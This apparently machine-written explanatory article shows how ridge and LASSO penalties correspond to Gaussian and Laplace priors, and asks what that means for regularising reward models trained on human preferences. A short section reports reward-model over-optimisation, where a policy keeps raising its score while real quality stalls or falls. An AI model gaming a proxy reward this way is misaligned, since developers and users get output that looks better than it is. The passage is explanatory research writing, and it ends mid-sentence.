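# Ridge and LASSO as Bayesian estimates, and what that view implies for penalising learned reward models

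## What are ridge regression, the LASSO and a reward model?

Ridge regression and the LASSO fit a linear model to data while keeping its coefficients small. Both start from least squares, the standard fitting method, and add a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. The penalised answer is also the most probable set of coefficients for someone who believed, before seeing any data, that the coefficients lay near zero. Machine-learning researchers face a related fitting problem when they train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human choices to give a piece of text a numerical score. Developers use these scores to make chatbots more helpful. The choices are noisy and there are never enough of them, so researchers may want to use the same kind of penalty and interpret it in the same way.

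### Least squares and two penalties

A linear model predicts an outcome y from several measured quantities, the predictors x₁, x₂ and so on. It multiplies each predictor by a number and adds up the results. Those numbers are the weights, w. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Here i runs over the observations and w·xᵢ stands for the weighted sum of the predictors.

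Suppose a house has two electric heaters, each of which uses 1 kilowatt-hour for every hour it runs. The householder doesn't know these rates and tries to estimate them from the meter. On Monday both heaters run for one hour and the meter shows 2.0. On Tuesday the first runs for 1 hour and the second for 1.1 hours, and the meter shows 2.3 instead of the correct 2.1. Least squares fits both readings exactly with weights of −1 for the first heater and 3 for the second, which is impossible because a heater can't give electricity back. The weights also predict badly on other days. If the first heater runs for two hours and the second for one, the house uses 3 kilowatt-hours, but the weights predict 1. This is called overfitting, because the weights fit the measurement error as well as the underlying pattern.

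The trouble arises because the two heaters run for nearly the same time, so the data hardly distinguish them. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, analysed this situation with industrial data in mind. They showed that when predictors move together, least-squares weights tend to come out far too large, and that the results often make no sense in terms of the physics or chemistry behind the data. Their remedy, which Hoerl had first suggested in 1962, amounts to minimising

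Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The number λ is the penalty strength, and here it multiplies a penalty that joins the summed squared error, not the average. With λ = 0.1 the heaters' weights become 0.95 and 1.10. They miss Monday's reading by 0.05 and Tuesday's by 0.14, and for the later day they predict 3.0. (The example flatters ridge, because the true weights are small and equal.)

Ridge regression lowers the variance of the estimated weights but adds bias. Variance is how much the estimates would change if someone repeated the measurements, and bias is how far their average would be from the true weights. As λ rises from zero, variance falls quickly while bias at first hardly grows. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives estimates with a smaller expected squared distance from the true weights than least squares does. But the best λ depends on the true weights and the size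 of the noise, which the analyst does not know.

Ridge shrinks every weight but almost never makes one exactly zero, so a model with forty predictors still has forty predictors afterwards. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted the stability of ridge together with a shorter list of predictors. The LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values:

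Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, ridge divides each least-squares weight by 1 + λ, while the LASSO moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, λ/2, and stops at zero. With λ = 1, least-squares weights of 3 and 0.4 become 1.5 and 0.2 under ridge, and 2.5 and exactly 0 under the LASSO. Both penalties treat all weights alike, so analysts normally put the predictors on a common scale first.

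Dropping a predictor can make predictions worse. With λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives the heaters weights of 0 and 2.03, which fit the two readings well enough but predict only 2.03 for the day on which the house uses 3. In Tibshirani's simulations, too, the better method depended on the true weights. He fitted small data sets with eight predictors and chose each penalty's strength by testing on held-out data. When all eight true weights were 0.85, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge, 5.30 for the LASSO and 6.50 for plain least squares. When only one true weight differed from zero, the error was 0.89 for the LASSO, 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge.

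### Prior, posterior and the most probable weights

So whether a choice of penalty helps or hurts depends on the true weights, and an analyst often has some idea of what they are in advance. Bayesian statistics formally includes such ideas in the calculation.

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the model assigns to the observed data if those weights are the true ones. Suppose the electricity meter's errors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The absurd weights, −1 and 3, have the highest likelihood because they require no meter error. The true weights, 1 and 1, require one error of 0.2 and have 61% of that likelihood, so the readings alone favour the absurd weights only slightly.

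The prior is a probability distribution over the weights that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. One example is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This standard deviation is called the prior scale, τ, and describes how far from zero the analyst expects the weights to lie. Under this prior, the weights 1 and 1 have about 55 times the density of −1 and 3. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Multiplying the likelihood ratio of 0.61 by 55 gives about 33, so the true weights, 1 and 1, have about 33 times the posterior density of −1 and 3.

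A posterior is a distribution, but most uses need a single estimate. Herbach and Gorman (2008), in *COS 424*, notes on a Princeton lecture by the statistician David Blei, describe two ways to get one. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of weights at which the posterior density is highest. The posterior mean averages all possible sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The two are equal when the posterior is Gaussian but can differ otherwise.

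Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced ridge regression, noted that a ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Tibshirani, who introduced the LASSO, explained in a short section that its estimate is the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, which he called double-exponential. The Laplace distribution, whose scale is written b, has a sharp point at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so under this prior most weights are likely to be tiny and a few large. Analysts can use either penalty without believing the matching prior. Herbach and Gorman say that a prior should ideally reflect real knowledge about the weights, but that in practice it often does not; for ridge, analysts usually choose λ by checking predictions on held-out data.

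### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Least squares requires a measured outcome for every observation. The quality of a piece of writing has no such measurement, but people can usually say which of two pieces is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a neural network to the choices. Later papers applied this approach to language models. The data set for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields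 36 pairs.

The network that learns from these pairs usually starts as an ordinary language model. At each position in a text, such a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its final layer uses the hidden state to predict the next word. To make a reward model, engineers replace that final layer with a reward head, a linear layer that turns the last hidden state h into one number, the score r = w·h. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the head starts with random weights. The last step of a reward model is thus a linear model like the one in the heater example, with the entries of the hidden state as predictors. Unlike in that example, the predictors themselves normally change during training, because the layers below the head are adjusted too.

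Scores have to connect to choices somehow, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so developers typically shift the scores to have a mean of zero on some reference set.

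Training then looks for the network weights that make the observed choices most probable. For each pair, with r_c the score of the chosen response and r_r that of the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(r_c − r_r)

and training minimises its average over all pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, or logistic loss. A pair whose chosen response leads by two points adds 0.13 to the total before averaging, a tie adds 0.69, and a chosen response that trails by two points adds 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood, the same principle that least squares follows when the noise is Gaussian, and it includes no prior.

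Reward models are usually trained on little data about each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot rankings based on users' votes. One such ranking covered 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. A response in a typical preference data set appears in only one comparison. That is not enough to estimate its score, so the estimate depends on the network finding features that many responses share. The choices are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

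### What the score is for

Developers use a reward model to get a better policy. The policy is the language model that they train, or whose outputs they select, to score well on the reward model.

One route is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

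r(x, y) − κ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the policy, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the model from which training started. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The KL coefficient κ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as its starting model to produce some response, that response loses 2.3κ from its score. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty keeps some variety in the policy's outputs and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular restraint of its type, used in most implementations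 as of 2026.

The other route is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Raising n selects more strongly for a high score, much as a longer training run does.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found it with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Lambert points out that it differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

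A KL penalty restrains the policy but does not change the reward model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues restrained the reward model itself by putting a squared penalty on its weights, adjusting the strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Lambert reports that most reward models now have no regularisation beyond the standard loss, and that developers commonly make one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. More data would help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best quality attainable with best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or more slowly.

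When comparisons are sparse and the people making them disagree more than a quarter of the time, a Bayesian would temper the evidence with a prior. In regression, a penalty corresponds to a prior, but that result assumes a linear model, noise of known size and a prior fixed in advance. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a reward model, so it is unclear whether a penalty on one can express how far its developers should trust the preference data.

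## Why does a squared penalty match a Gaussian prior, and an absolute penalty a Laplace prior?

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, and taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum of two terms. One term measures how badly the weights fit the data. The other depends only on the weights and acts as the penalty. A Gaussian density has a square in its exponent, so it gives a squared penalty, while a Laplace density has an absolute value there and gives an absolute penalty. The noise and the prior scale determine the penalty strength λ.

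### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Suppose that each outcome equals a weighted sum of the predictors plus an error, yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, and that the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The likelihood of a set of weights is then a product with one Gaussian density per observation:

p(y|w) = Πᵢ (2πσ²)^(−1/2) exp[−(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²]

For ridge, each weight gets an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ²:

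p(w) = Πⱼ (2πτ²)^(−1/2) exp[−wⱼ² / 2τ²]

Bayes' rule combines them:

p(w|y) = p(y|w) p(w) / p(y)

Because the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, the MAP estimate is also the w that makes −log p(w|y) as small as possible. Taking logarithms of the products above gives

−log p(w|y) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (1/2τ²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant

The constant collects p(y) and the factors in front of the exponentials, none of which depends on w. Multiplying everything by 2σ² does not move the minimum, and it leaves

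Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σⱼ wⱼ²

This is ridge regression, with the penalty added to the summed squared error and **λ = σ²/τ²**.

For the LASSO only the prior changes. Independent Laplace priors with scale b have the density

p(w) = Πⱼ (1/2b) exp(−|wⱼ|/b)

and minus its logarithm is (1/b) Σⱼ |wⱼ| plus a constant. Multiplying by 2σ² as before gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (2σ²/b) Σⱼ |wⱼ|

so **λ = 2σ²/b**. A flat prior, which has the same density at all weights, adds only a constant, and as *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) notes, the MAP estimate is then ordinary least squares. These results show only where two functions have their minimum, not what an analyst who uses the penalty must believe.

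Both formulas have the noise variance in the numerator and the prior scale in the denominator, so the penalty should be stronger when the measurements are noisy or when we are confident that the weights are small. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) observes that a single λ doesn't show how much each factor contributes. In ridge, λ = 1 could reflect precise data and a narrow prior, or noisy data and a wide one.

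For the two heaters, the meter's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the prior scale was 1, so ridge should use λ = 0.2²/1² = 0.04, which gives weights of 0.90 and 1.17. The earlier calculations used λ = 0.1, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with τ = 0.63 for ridge and a Laplace prior with b = 0.8 for the LASSO.

Changing the units affects the two penalty strengths differently. If the householder reads the meter in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the readings and the weights become 1,000 times larger, and so do σ, τ and b. Ridge's λ stays the same, but the LASSO's λ must be 1,000 times larger to give the same answer.

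Published formulas for λ also differ, usually because of an easily missed convention. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error when solving the LASSO for one weight, which halves the λ needed for the same result. Slides from SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* use λ = 1/τ² in an example where the noise variance is 1. Tibshirani gave the scale of the Laplace prior as 1/λ, without the noise variance. Translating a λ into a prior scale therefore requires checking these conventions.

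### One weight at a time

The difference between the two penalties is easiest to see when the predictors are orthonormal, meaning they are uncorrelated and the squares of each predictor's values add up to 1. The summed squared error then splits into a separate term, (z − w)², for each weight w, where z is the least-squares estimate of that weight.

Ridge minimises (z − w)² + λw². The slope of this expression is −2(z − w) + 2λw, which is zero at

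w = z/(1 + λ)

The LASSO minimises (z − w)² + λ|w|. When w is positive, the slope is −2(z − w) + λ, which is zero at w = z − λ/2. This solution is positive, and therefore valid, only if z is above λ/2. If z lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at w = 0, and if z is below −λ/2, it is at w = z + λ/2. This shift towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, is called soft thresholding.

A fair comparison needs equally wide priors, so we set the noise variance and both prior variances to 1. For the Gaussian, this means τ² = 1 and λ = 1. A Laplace distribution has variance 2b², so b = 0.71, λ = 2.83, and the LASSO moves every estimate by 1.41.

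| Least-squares estimate z | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.59 |

Ridge and the LASSO shrink an estimate equally at z = 2.83. The LASSO shrinks smaller estimates more and larger ones less, because the Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. For example, an estimate of 10 is ten standard deviations from zero. Such a large weight is extremely unlikely under the Gaussian prior, so ridge halves the estimate. It is only unusual under the Laplace prior, so the LASSO shrinks it less.

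The exact zeros come from the sharp peak of the Laplace density at zero. If z = 0.4, moving the weight from 0 to 0.01 raises the log-likelihood by 0.00395. Under the Gaussian prior, the move lowers the log-prior by only 0.00005, because the Gaussian is flat at its peak, so the move is worthwhile. Under the Laplace prior, it lowers the log-prior by 0.014, which is more than the gain in log-likelihood. As the weight moves from zero towards z, the log-likelihood initially rises at a rate of |z|/σ², while the Laplace log-density falls at a constant rate of 1/b. The weight therefore stays at zero whenever |z| is below σ²/b, which equals λ/2.

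The Laplace distribution is continuous and gives the value zero no probability, so someone with a Laplace prior does not expect any weight to be exactly zero. The zeros appear in LASSO only because the MAP estimate is the location of the posterior's peak.

When predictors are correlated, the weights can't be solved for one at a time, and Tibshirani explained the zeros with a picture. Minimising the penalised error is the same as minimising the plain squared error while keeping the total of the absolute weights below some limit. With two weights, the allowed region is a square with its corners on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. Weights that fit equally well form ellipses around the least-squares estimate, and the smallest ellipse that reaches the square often touches it at a corner. Ridge's allowed region is a circle, which has no corners. In the heater example, the ellipse touches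 the square at the corner where the weights are 0 and 2.03, so the LASSO dropped the first heater.

### Directions that the data measure badly

The one-weight formula doesn't show how ridge treats correlated predictors. The data may determine some combinations of their weights well and others hardly at all. For example, the sum of the two heaters' weights can be estimated quite accurately from the meter readings, but the readings contain almost no information about the difference.

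The singular value decomposition makes this exact by finding perpendicular directions in the space of weights along which the squared error separates, as it does for orthonormal predictors. Each direction has a singular value d. If the weights move one unit along that direction, the squared changes in the predictions for the observed data add up to d², so when d is small, the predictions barely change.

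Let c be the least-squares estimate's position along one direction, and a the position that ridge chooses. The part of the penalised error that depends on a is

d²(c − a)² + λa²

and setting its slope to zero gives

a = c · d²/(d² + λ)

Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares estimate in each direction by d²/(d² + λ). This factor rises from near 0 when d² is much smaller than λ to near 1 when d² is much larger.

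For the heaters, the two directions are roughly the sum and the difference of the weights, with d² equal to 4.21 and 0.0024. With λ = 0.1, ridge keeps 98% of the least-squares estimate along the sum and 2% along the difference. Least squares gave weights of −1 and 3. Their sum is about right but their difference is far too large, and ridge removes almost all of that difference.

*Mathematics of Data Science* connects this fraction to signal processing. Since λ = σ²/τ², the ratio d²/λ equals d²τ²/σ². This is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in one direction, the variance that the prior predicts for the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. Ridge keeps the fraction SNR/(1 + SNR), which is the gain of a Wiener filter, the best linear way to recover a signal from a noisy measurement. For the heaters, the SNR is about 42 for the sum and 0.024 for the difference.

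Heavy shrinkage in a badly measured direction gives a good estimate only if the prior is good in that direction. Suppose the first heater is broken and uses nothing, the second uses 2 kilowatt-hours per hour, and the meter makes no errors. The meter shows 2.0 on Monday and 2.2 on Tuesday. Least squares finds the correct weights, 0 and 2. Ridge with λ = 0.1 returns 0.95 and 1.05, almost the same answer as before. The prior almost entirely determines the estimated difference between the heaters, and the householder couldn't tell from the fit to the two readings that the weights are wrong, because the predictions miss by less than 0.11.

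The LASSO has no comparable formula. A Gaussian prior with equal variances is the same in every direction, so it keeps its form along whatever axes the data determine. The Laplace prior's density has ridges along the original axes, and it favours zero weights for individual predictors, not for combinations of them.

### How the prior fades as data accumulate

The ridge estimate is also an ordinary least-squares estimate on a slightly larger data set, a reading that *Elliptical Insights* (2013) credits to Marquardt (1970). The larger data set includes one imaginary observation for each weight, with the outcome set to zero, the matching predictor set to √λ, and all other predictors set to zero. For the heaters with λ = 0.1, this adds two imaginary days. The first heater runs alone for 19 minutes on one day, the second runs alone for 19 minutes on the other, and the meter reads zero on both.

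Two imaginary days matter a great deal beside two real ones. Beside two thousand they matter very little. If the householder repeats the Monday and Tuesday measurements n times, every d² becomes n times larger while σ²/τ² stays the same, and ridge keeps

nd²/(nd² + λ)

of the estimate. After 100 repetitions the fraction along the difference has risen from 2% to 70%, and after 1,000 it is 96%. The LASSO behaves similarly. In the one-weight example, ten times as much data cuts its shift from 1.41 to 0.14, so an estimate that remains at 0.4 now yields a weight of 0.26 instead of zero.

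This fading depends on keeping λ fixed while adding the penalty to the *summed* error. Machine-learning software often averages the error over the n observations instead, and a penalty strength of λ′ with the average has the same effect as nλ′ with the sum. The matching prior variance is then σ²/(nλ′), so keeping λ′ fixed while collecting more data amounts to assuming a narrower prior around zero. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* writes its Gaussian prior this way, with the number of observations in the exponent. With two readings, λ′ = 0.05 matches the earlier prior scale of 0.63. With 200 readings, the same λ′ matches a scale of 0.063, and ridge still keeps only 2% along the difference.

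### Other priors and their penalties

The same steps work for any prior, since the penalty is minus the logarithm of the prior density, multiplied by 2σ² when added to the summed squared error.

If the analyst expects the weights to lie near some values w₀, the Gaussian prior can be centred there instead of on zero. The penalty becomes λ Σⱼ (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)², and ridge shrinks the weights towards w₀. *Incorporating priors in learning* (2025) uses this form to bring in expert knowledge, and *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) points out that a good centre reduces the bias that shrinkage causes. If both heaters are labelled 1 kilowatt-hour per hour, centring the prior for each weight on 1 gives weights of 1.00 and 1.10.

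Nor do the weights need equal and independent priors. *Linear regression in the Bayesian framework* (2019) starts from a Gaussian prior with any covariance matrix C, which describes how widely each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The penalty is then

σ² (w − w₀)ᵀ C⁻¹ (w − w₀)

Someone who knows that the two heaters are the same model, but not how much energy that model uses, could give their weights a prior correlation of 0.9. The penalty would then be 19 times as strong on the difference between the weights as on their sum. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) instead gives each singular direction its own prior variance v. In a direction with singular value d, ridge then keeps a fraction d²/(d² + σ²/v) of the least-squares estimate, where σ² is the noise variance.

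The elastic net (Zou and Hastie, 2005) combines a squared and an absolute penalty. Adding penalties multiplies the corresponding priors, so the matching density has a sharp peak at zero like the Laplace and tails that fall off like the Gaussian's. For one weight with orthonormal predictors, the elastic net moves the unpenalised estimate z towards zero by half the absolute penalty's strength, then divides the result by one plus the squared penalty's strength. With both strengths at 1, a z of 3 becomes 1.25 and a z of 0.4 becomes zero. According to *Sampling the Bayesian Elastic Net* (2025), the elastic net estimate is the peak of the posterior for any fixed σ².

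### What the equivalence requires

These results rest on four conditions, and a reward model puts all of them in doubt.

- The model is linear. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule works for other models too, and Wu, Deniz and colleagues (2018), in *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification*, apply it to a wide range of models of how neurons respond to sights and sounds. But the guarantee that ridge has a single best answer, and the formula for how much it shrinks each direction, both depend on predictions that are linear in the weights.

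- The noise model is correct and its variance is known. Squared error is minus the logarithm of a Gaussian density, so it is the right loss only for Gaussian errors. An unknown variance causes trouble even then. Park and Casella, in *The Bayesian Lasso* (2008), constructed an example with ten observations, a least-squares weight of 5 and a Laplace scale of 1/3, in which the joint posterior for the weight and the variance has two peaks. If σ² is 1/8, the LASSO moves the weight by only 0.4, and the close fit supports the low variance. If σ² is 2.9, the LASSO sets the weight to zero, and the poor fit supports the high variance. Park and Casella avoid the second peak by making the prior scale proportional to σ.

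- The analyst fixes the prior before seeing the data. Choosing λ by its performance on held-out data, the usual practice, already departs from this.

- The peak is a good summary of the posterior. For ridge this makes no difference, because the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean. For the LASSO it does. In the one-weight example with z = 0.4, the posterior peaks at zero but has a mean of 0.15. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022) argues for the mean on the ground that it minimises the expected squared error, both in the weights and in the fitted outcomes.

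## Does using the penalty commit you to the prior?

Using the penalty does not commit you to the prior. A Gaussian prior leads to a squared penalty and a Laplace prior to an absolute one, but an analyst can arrive at either penalty from a different prior, or from none. Even someone who holds a Laplace prior may do better without the LASSO, because the LASSO estimate is the peak of the posterior, which can be a poor guide to the rest of it. These points apply even in linear regression with Gaussian noise of known size, where the equivalence is strongest.

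### The same penalty from a different prior

Suppose a house has a battery that is either charging, using 1 kilowatt-hour every hour, or discharging, returning the same amount. Its weight is therefore 1 or −1, and the householder considers the two equally likely. She takes one hourly reading, z, from a meter whose errors have a variance of 1. Her posterior mean is tanh(z), the hyperbolic tangent of z, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For example, a reading of 0.5 gives a posterior mean of 0.46.

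A penalised least-squares problem has exactly the same answer. We need a penalty pen(w) such that (z − w)² + pen(w) has its minimum at w = tanh(z). The slope, −2(z − w) + pen′(w), must be zero there, and at that point z equals artanh(w), the inverse function. So pen′(w) = 2[artanh(w) − w], and integrating gives

pen(w) = 2w·artanh(w) + log(1 − w²) − w²

This penalty is 0 at w = 0, rises to 0.39 at w = ±1 and is infinite outside that range. Suppose a colleague sees only the penalty and reads it as minus the log-prior times 2σ². He will infer a prior that is nearly flat between −1 and 1 and highest at zero, whereas the householder's real prior rules out zero.

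The battery example illustrates a general result. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that with Gaussian noise the posterior mean under any prior solves some penalised least-squares problem. This works because the posterior mean always rises with the reading, at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, which is positive. Each possible estimate therefore comes from exactly one reading, and that reading fixes the slope of the penalty at that estimate. The penalty is generally not minus the log of the prior, but for a Gaussian prior it is, so ridge has the same prior whether we interpret its estimate as the posterior's peak or its mean.

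The LASSO cannot be a posterior mean under any prior, because it returns zero for a range of readings, while a posterior mean changes whenever the reading does. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, conclude that when the design is invertible (as many observations as weights, and no redundant predictors), a penalty that produces exact zeros never minimises the expected squared error.

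Gribonval's original result covers the case in which each weight has its own noisy reading. Gribonval and Machart extended it to linear models with any full-rank set of predictors and with correlated noise. They rescale the data so that the noise is equal and uncorrelated, then use the singular value decomposition to reduce the problem to Gribonval's original case. The resulting penalty depends on the predictors and the noise as well as on the prior. If the householder buys a better meter, with an error variance of 0.25, her penalty gains a hump at zero and two low points very close to −1 and 1, even though her beliefs about the battery haven't changed. When there are more weights than observations, many different penalties give the same estimate.

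The result also limits which posterior means an easily solved penalty can produce. Gribonval and Machart showed that in the invertible case the penalty is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) only if the probability density of the observations is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The better meter's readings cluster around two values, so their density is not log-concave and no convex penalty can give the householder her posterior mean.

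A penalty alone doesn't determine a prior, because a Bayesian estimate also depends on a loss function, which measures how bad each possible error would be. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, while the posterior's peak, or mode, corresponds to a loss under which all errors are equally bad. The same penalty can therefore produce the posterior mean under one prior and the posterior mode under another.

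### When the Laplace prior is true and the LASSO loses

The choice of loss matters even when the analyst has the correct prior. In the earlier one-weight example, with noise variance 1 and weights drawn from a Laplace distribution with variance 1, the least-squares estimate has an average squared error of 1. The LASSO, with the λ of 2.83 that matches this prior, reduces the error to 0.57. Ridge with λ = 1 reduces it further, to 0.50, even though it corresponds to the wrong prior. The posterior mean under the Laplace prior has an error of 0.48, the lowest possible.

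Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, found a more striking failure when there are fewer measurements than weights. They draw N weights independently from a Laplace distribution and take m error-free measurements. Each measurement is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by a random Gaussian number. Since m is smaller than N, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. The L1 estimate is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which the LASSO approaches as the noise goes to zero. The least-squares estimate is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, which ridge approaches in the same limit.

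With N weights and m measurements, the squared error of least squares averages 1 − m/N of the weights' sum of squares. To test sparse methods generously, Gribonval and colleagues gave one of them an oracle that reveals which k weights are largest, so that it only has to fit those. They proved that for very large N, least squares still has the smaller error whenever m/N is below about 0.15, whatever fixed fraction of m is chosen for k. With 1,000 weights and 100 measurements, their formulas give an error of 90% for least squares and about 93% for the oracle method with the best choice of k. For the L1 estimate itself, they relied on 5,000 simulations.

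An estimate with a 90% error is not useful, even if it beats the oracle. Least squares also loses its advantage with more data, and at 500 measurements the oracle is much more accurate. But the theorem refutes the popular argument that the L1 penalty succeeds in practice because real signals follow a Laplace distribution and the L1 estimate is the most probable signal under that distribution.

The reason for the failure is that draws from a Laplace distribution are not sparse. None of the weights is exactly zero, and only about one in ten lies within a tenth of the scale b of zero. Nor do a few large weights dominate the rest. According to Gribonval and colleagues, the share of the sum of squares that lies outside the largest fraction q of the weights is

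1 − q[1 + log(1/q) + ½ log²(1/q)]

If the weights follow a Laplace prior, the largest 10% of them hold 60% of the sum of squares, compared with 44% for a Gaussian, and the largest third hold 90%. With 100 measurements of 1,000 weights, the L1 estimate sets at least 900 weights to zero. Even if those are the smallest weights, together they hold about 40% of the sum of squares.

Sparse methods do well when the weights come from a distribution with much heavier tails than the Laplace. Gribonval and colleagues proved that if the distribution has infinite variance, the relative error of the L1 estimate goes to zero as N grows, for any fixed ratio of measurements to weights. *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) describes the L1 estimate as a good approximation to the posterior mean under a heavy-tailed prior. A heavy-tailed prior therefore explains the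 LASSO's success better than the Laplace prior used to derive it.

### A good peak in a bad posterior

When most of the true weights are exactly zero, the LASSO estimate can be very accurate. In *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015) asked whether the posterior around that estimate is equally good. They studied n weights with one reading each and a noise variance of 1, so a Laplace prior with scale b corresponds to a LASSO penalty of strength λ = 2/b added to the summed squared error. If s weights are nonzero and λ is about 2√(2 log n), the LASSO's total squared error is of order s log n, which is close to the best any method can guarantee.

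For the posterior, they assumed that all the true weights are zero and that λ may change with n, provided that **√n/λ → ∞**. In other words, λ must grow more slowly than √n, as the usual choice does. (Castillo and colleagues write the penalty strength as 2λ, so their λ is half of this one, but the condition is the same.) They proved that there is then a positive constant δ for which the posterior probability of lying within a distance

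δ√n · min(2/λ, 1)

of the true weights goes to zero on average. With the usual λ, this distance is of order √(n/log n). The peak's distance from the truth is only of order √(s log n).

The gap is large in practice. With 10,000 weights, all truly zero, the usual choice is λ = 8.58. The LASSO then moves every reading towards zero by 4.29, and with a probability of 84% it correctly sets all 10,000 weights to exactly zero. A typical draw from the posterior is about 33 away from that answer, because each of its 10,000 weights is off by about 0.3. The posterior mean is about 10 away, and the raw readings are about 100 away.

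A Laplace prior has a single scale, which has to be small for the many weights that are zero and large enough for the few that are not. At λ = 8.58, b is 0.23, which is too wide for the zeros and too narrow for the rest, so the LASSO turns a reading of 5 into a weight of 0.7. Castillo and colleagues attribute the good performance of the peak to its geometry, the corners that produce exact zeros, and not to its connection with Bayes' rule. They call the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification". Their theorem covers only this simple design with no true effects, but that case should be easy for a method meant for sparse weights. An analyst who plans to use the whole posterior, as some researchers do with reward models, has reason to avoid this prior.

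### Priors that do produce sparse weights

The spike-and-slab prior sets how many weights matter separately from how large those weights are. Each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − r (the spike) and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution (the slab), which may itself be a Laplace. With r = 0.001, about ten weights in a draw of 10,000 are nonzero.

Castillo and colleagues proved that the whole posterior under such a prior concentrates around the true weights about as fast as the LASSO estimate does, provided the predictors are not too strongly correlated and the prior makes large numbers of nonzero weights very improbable. The spread of the posterior then gives usable error bars. The drawback is computation, because every subset of the predictors is a separate possibility, and forty predictors have about a trillion subsets. In 2015, Castillo and colleagues knew of algorithms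 that handled hundreds or thousands of predictors, but the LASSO could handle far larger problems.

The horseshoe prior avoids the subsets. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe*, describe it as a Gaussian prior in which every weight has its own random scale:

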